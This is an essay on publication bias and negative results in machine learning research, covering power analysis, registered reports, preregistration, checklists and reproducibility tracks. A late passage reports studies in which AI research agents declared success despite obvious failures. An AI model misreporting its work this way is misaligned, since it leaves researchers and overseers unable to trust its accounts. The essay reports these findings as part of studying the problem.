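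Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) reports that researchers still too readily treat a non-significant result as evidence of no meaningful effect. Karl and colleagues' formal definition of a negative result encourages the same mistake, because it includes any new method that isn't significantly better, even if the test was too small to detect an improvement.

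An informative negative result should meet four conditions:

- The authors had a reason to expect success, such as a theory or earlier positive results.
- They list the settings they searched for both the method and the baseline.
- Their code reproduces a known success, called a *positive control*, which makes a bug less likely.
- They made enough runs to detect the gain they expected.

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the expected gain is 1 point, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 11 runs of each method for 90% power. With *n* runs of each method, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/*n*), and 90% power requires the expected gain to be about 2.93 standard errors (1.645 + 1.282). With three runs of each method, the power is only about 45%.

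### A short report of a failure

Suppose a team tests an invented training method that shows a model the easiest examples first. Its report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason to expect success | Two papers report gains of about 1.2 points in sorting news articles by topic |
| Question | Does the method gain at least 1 point in sorting customer emails? |
| Search | 40 settings each for the method and the baseline, chosen on data kept separate from the test set, with the full list in the code |
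| Positive control | The same code gains 1.1 points on the news articles |
| Runs | 11 seeds per method, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points |
| Result | A gain of 0.1 points (90% interval −0.5 to 0.7) |
| Conclusion | A gain of 1 point on these emails is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible |
| Not tested | Larger models and other languages |

With three seeds and the same average, the interval would run from about −1.0 to 1.2. The result would be inconclusive, because that range includes both no gain and the full expected gain.

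The positive control matters just as much. Sungmin Lee's *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* separates failures caused by flawed methods, failures in sound experiments, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. Without the control, this report would belong to the third group.

A report like this fits on half a page, so a team can put it in the appendix of another paper. Karl and colleagues want conferences to encourage such sections without raising a paper's score for having one, because higher scores might lead authors to invent failures.

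### What each remedy can fix

Each remedy acts on a different part of the problem, and none fully solves all of it.

| Remedy | Failures never written up | Reviewers' preference for wins | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | Fewer, once a plan is accepted | Removed | Much reduced |
| Hiding results from reviewers | Little change | Reduced | Little change |
| Preregistration | Easier to count | No change | Visible if somebody checks |
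| Workshops and journals for failures | Somewhat fewer | Reduced at that venue | Little change |
| Reporting checklists | No change | No change | Somewhat reduced |
| Replication and refutation tracks | Fewer, for published methods only | Reduced in that track | Sometimes exposed later |

### Registered reports

The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer them, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Once reviewers approve the question, methods and planned analysis, a journal promises to publish the final paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. The authors can add other analyses afterwards.

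The best-known evidence that reviewing without regard to outcome works comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 registered reports, which are accepted before the results are known.

The standard papers and registered reports may differ in other ways. *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier description of the project, explains that the standard papers were a random sample of those containing a phrase like "test the hypothesis", while the registered reports came from a list kept by the Center for Open Science. Besides saving the registered report format for risky ideas, researchers may use it to replicate findings they doubt, and those who adopted it early may have been unusually careful.

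Publication bias alone would have to be extreme to explain the gap between 44% and 96%. If 44% of all hypotheses hold up and journals publish every positive result, they would have to publish only about one in 30 negative results to reach 96%. In the TESS survey experiments, null results were about a third as likely to be published as strong ones, and that ratio would raise 44% only to about 70%. The other 26 points must come from stronger publication bias, selective reporting, hypotheses written after the results, or real differences between the groups.

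A comparison in parapsychology is smaller but easier to interpret, because most scientists expect no real effects in that field. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* found that 28.4% of 232 statistical tests in standard papers were significant, compared with 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. That rate is within the registered reports' 95% interval of 4.0% to 16.8%.

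The gap may be smaller in other fields. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a 2026 survey of sports science, only 10% of 2,006 articles were preregistered, but the results supported the hypothesis in just 55.5% of the articles that stated one.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel or creative. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that registered reports will be dull.

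*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils et al., 2019) proposed the same procedure for machine learning under the name "results-blind" review. Workshops at NeurIPS tried it in 2020 and 2021. The *NeurIPS 2021 pre-registration workshop* told authors to write a proposal without confirmatory experiments and to run the experiments after acceptance. The procedure has not spread since then, and none of the NeurIPS tracks for 2026 uses it. Software engineering has gone further. ICSME continued its registered reports track with the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2026 (*Call for Registrations*).

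Slow review is one obstacle to registered reports. NeurIPS took about four and a half months to decide on papers in 2026, and few teams would wait that long before starting an experiment. Gencoglu and colleagues also point out that good reviewers are scarce, and registered reports need a review before the experiments and a check afterwards.

A harder problem is that a team can secretly run a small experiment first and then submit a plan that it knows will succeed. One protection is to test the method on data that didn't exist when the plan was accepted, such as new questions that the organisers release later.

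### Hiding the results from reviewers

Conferences could keep their current calendar and hide existing results from reviewers at first. Karl and colleagues suggest that authors start by submitting a short version with the idea and experimental set-up but no results. Reviewers would make an initial decision on that version, then see the results and check the full paper. Karl and colleagues offer this as an idea to discuss and have not tested it.

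The second check could reintroduce the bias if reviewers find new faults after seeing disappointing results. A conference could prevent this by letting reviewers reject at that stage only for errors or departures from the described method.

Hiding results from reviewers also comes late in the publication process. In the TESS data, most of the missing null results were lost before any reviewer saw them. Hiding results would help more if the reason authors withhold null results is that they expect reviewers to reject them.

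### Preregistration and checklists

In preregistration, researchers post a time-stamped public plan before running their experiments and later report any departures from it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people use the word for both reviewer-approved and unreviewed plans. Here it means unreviewed plans, which researchers can post without a conference's permission.

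A public list of plans would show how many studies were started but never published, a number that the statistical methods can only estimate. But researchers don't always follow their plans, and readers learn of this only when someone compares the papers with the records. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a check of clinical trials in which only 13% reported their outcomes exactly as registered, and a study of published TESS experiments in which about 70% of reports left out at least one outcome measure.

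Machine learning researchers often don't know in advance which settings will work. Bell and Kampman suggest preregistering the tuning procedure instead of the settings, and clearly separating preliminary experiments from the final test. This would work well for comparing a method with a baseline on a fixed budget, but less well for open-ended exploration. Karl and colleagues think the need for flexibility is one reason preregistration has not caught on in the field.

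Checklists are much more common. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020) describes how NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, along with a policy on sharing code. In 2026 NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question. A checklist can prompt authors to report the number of runs or how they tuned the baseline, but it can't reveal an experiment they never mention.

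Small rewards may also help. Bell and Kampman cite a journal where the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39% after it began awarding badges for open practices.

### Workshops, journals and conference tracks

The workshop series "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) may be the longest-running effort to publish negative results in machine learning. Its 2020 call for papers asked for a self-critique and rigorous results, but did not require authors to explain a failure if they could show why it mattered. The series met at ICLR in April 2026 to discuss negative results and limitations of language models, and the next meeting, on failures of AI in biology, is due at NeurIPS on 11 December. The papers from the 2025 ICLR workshop are published as a separate volume, which is worth searching for evidence against a method.

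Journals for negative results have done less well. Karl and colleagues reported in 2024 that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little recent activity. Workshops and special journals also bring less prestige than a main conference, so a researcher who has both a negative result and a new idea will usually write up the new idea.

NeurIPS sets a high bar for negative results in its main track, according to its 2026 reviewing guidelines. Authors must analyse why the result occurred, and the result must contradict a popular belief and change how researchers think about an important question. The guidelines sensibly don't require authors to fix the problem.

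The surprise condition means that the outcome still affects acceptance. The invented report on training order would probably not meet it, since few people have firm beliefs about that method. Neither of the two example papers NeurIPS lists is about a new method that failed. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other shows that standard theories don't explain why neural networks perform well on new data.

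Replications have a clearer route to publication. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at the 2018 ICLR conference, and it becomes an official NeurIPS track in December 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Papers must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which publishes them. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* calls the track an experiment and limits it to replications of work published since 2025. Information retrieval already had a similar track, and ECIR's 2026 *Call for Reproducibility Papers* did not require the reproduction to succeed.

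Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that correct earlier ones. NeurIPS published their proposal in its 2025 position paper track but has no track of that name in 2026. Such a track would give critics a prominent place to publish, but it would also reward them for finding faults. A critic could tune the original method too little, just as researchers do with the baselines for their own methods, so refutations also need a positive control.

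Replication and refutation tracks require an earlier published claim, so a new method that failed before publication has no comparable venue.

### Failures as information for AI systems

Lee argues that language models have made failed experiments more worth reporting. There was little point in writing a report when finding it took longer than repeating the experiment. A model can now search thousands of reports quickly, so even reports of obscure failures could be useful. Models can also reduce the work of writing them.

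There is good evidence that people use AI to write papers. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on samples from its datasets track and found that the share of papers scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. These figures don't show whether researchers write up more failures. Making papers easier to write won't persuade researchers to report failures if, like most of the TESS researchers, they think nobody would be interested. AI also makes positive papers easier to write, and Lee warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than none.

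Lee also argues that models learn from a literature that contains too few failures, so they may predict success for too many ideas. The best evidence that failures help comes from chemistry, where Toniato and colleagues improved a language model's predictions by training it on failed reactions as well as successful ones. This may not carry over to machine learning, because reaction records have a standard form and machine learning experiments can fail for many more reasons.

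Lee proposes a direct test of whether a model has inherited the literature's bias, but has not run it. The model would estimate the chance of success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from their plans. If it has inherited the bias, its estimates for the trials that failed should be too high. A second experiment would check whether giving the model examples of related failures improves its estimates.

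In *Dead Science Walking*, Kargi Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of claims that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. Chauhan puts the gap at 56 percentage points for psychology (92% minus 36%) but doesn't estimate it for machine learning.

Chauhan then argues that an AI research system makes the bias about 2.2 times worse as it finds papers, summarises them and evaluates its own ideas. This figure is the product of three multipliers (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) that Chauhan assumed after reading related studies, and nobody measured them in a working system. It also can't apply directly to the psychology gap. If a system found only positive claims, the share presented as successful would rise from 92% to 100%, and the gap would grow by about 14%, from 56 points to 64, unless the system also favoured false claims.

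Studies of AI agents doing research show them handling failure badly. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a system of six language model agents attempt four machine learning papers. Three attempts failed, and one recurring problem was that the system declared success despite obvious failures. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents' first hypotheses impressed experts, but when experiments disproved those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find new approaches.

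These are only six projects, and neither team tested whether a skewed literature was the cause. The agents may have learned to report success because their training rewarded finished tasks. In that case, publishing more failures would not help much.

Models may also fail to use negative information that is already public. Chauhan cites a study in which GPT-4o mini, now an old model, wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. A database of failures would therefore need to link each failure clearly to the claims it contradicts. Chauhan recommends recording the hypothesis, the method, the effect size and its uncertainty in a standard format.

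Machine learning has no equivalent of the clinical trial registry that Lee's test relies on, but AI agents can record every experiment they run, including the failures. A laboratory could give a model the plans from these logs and ask it to predict which experiments worked, first without the records of earlier failures and then with them.
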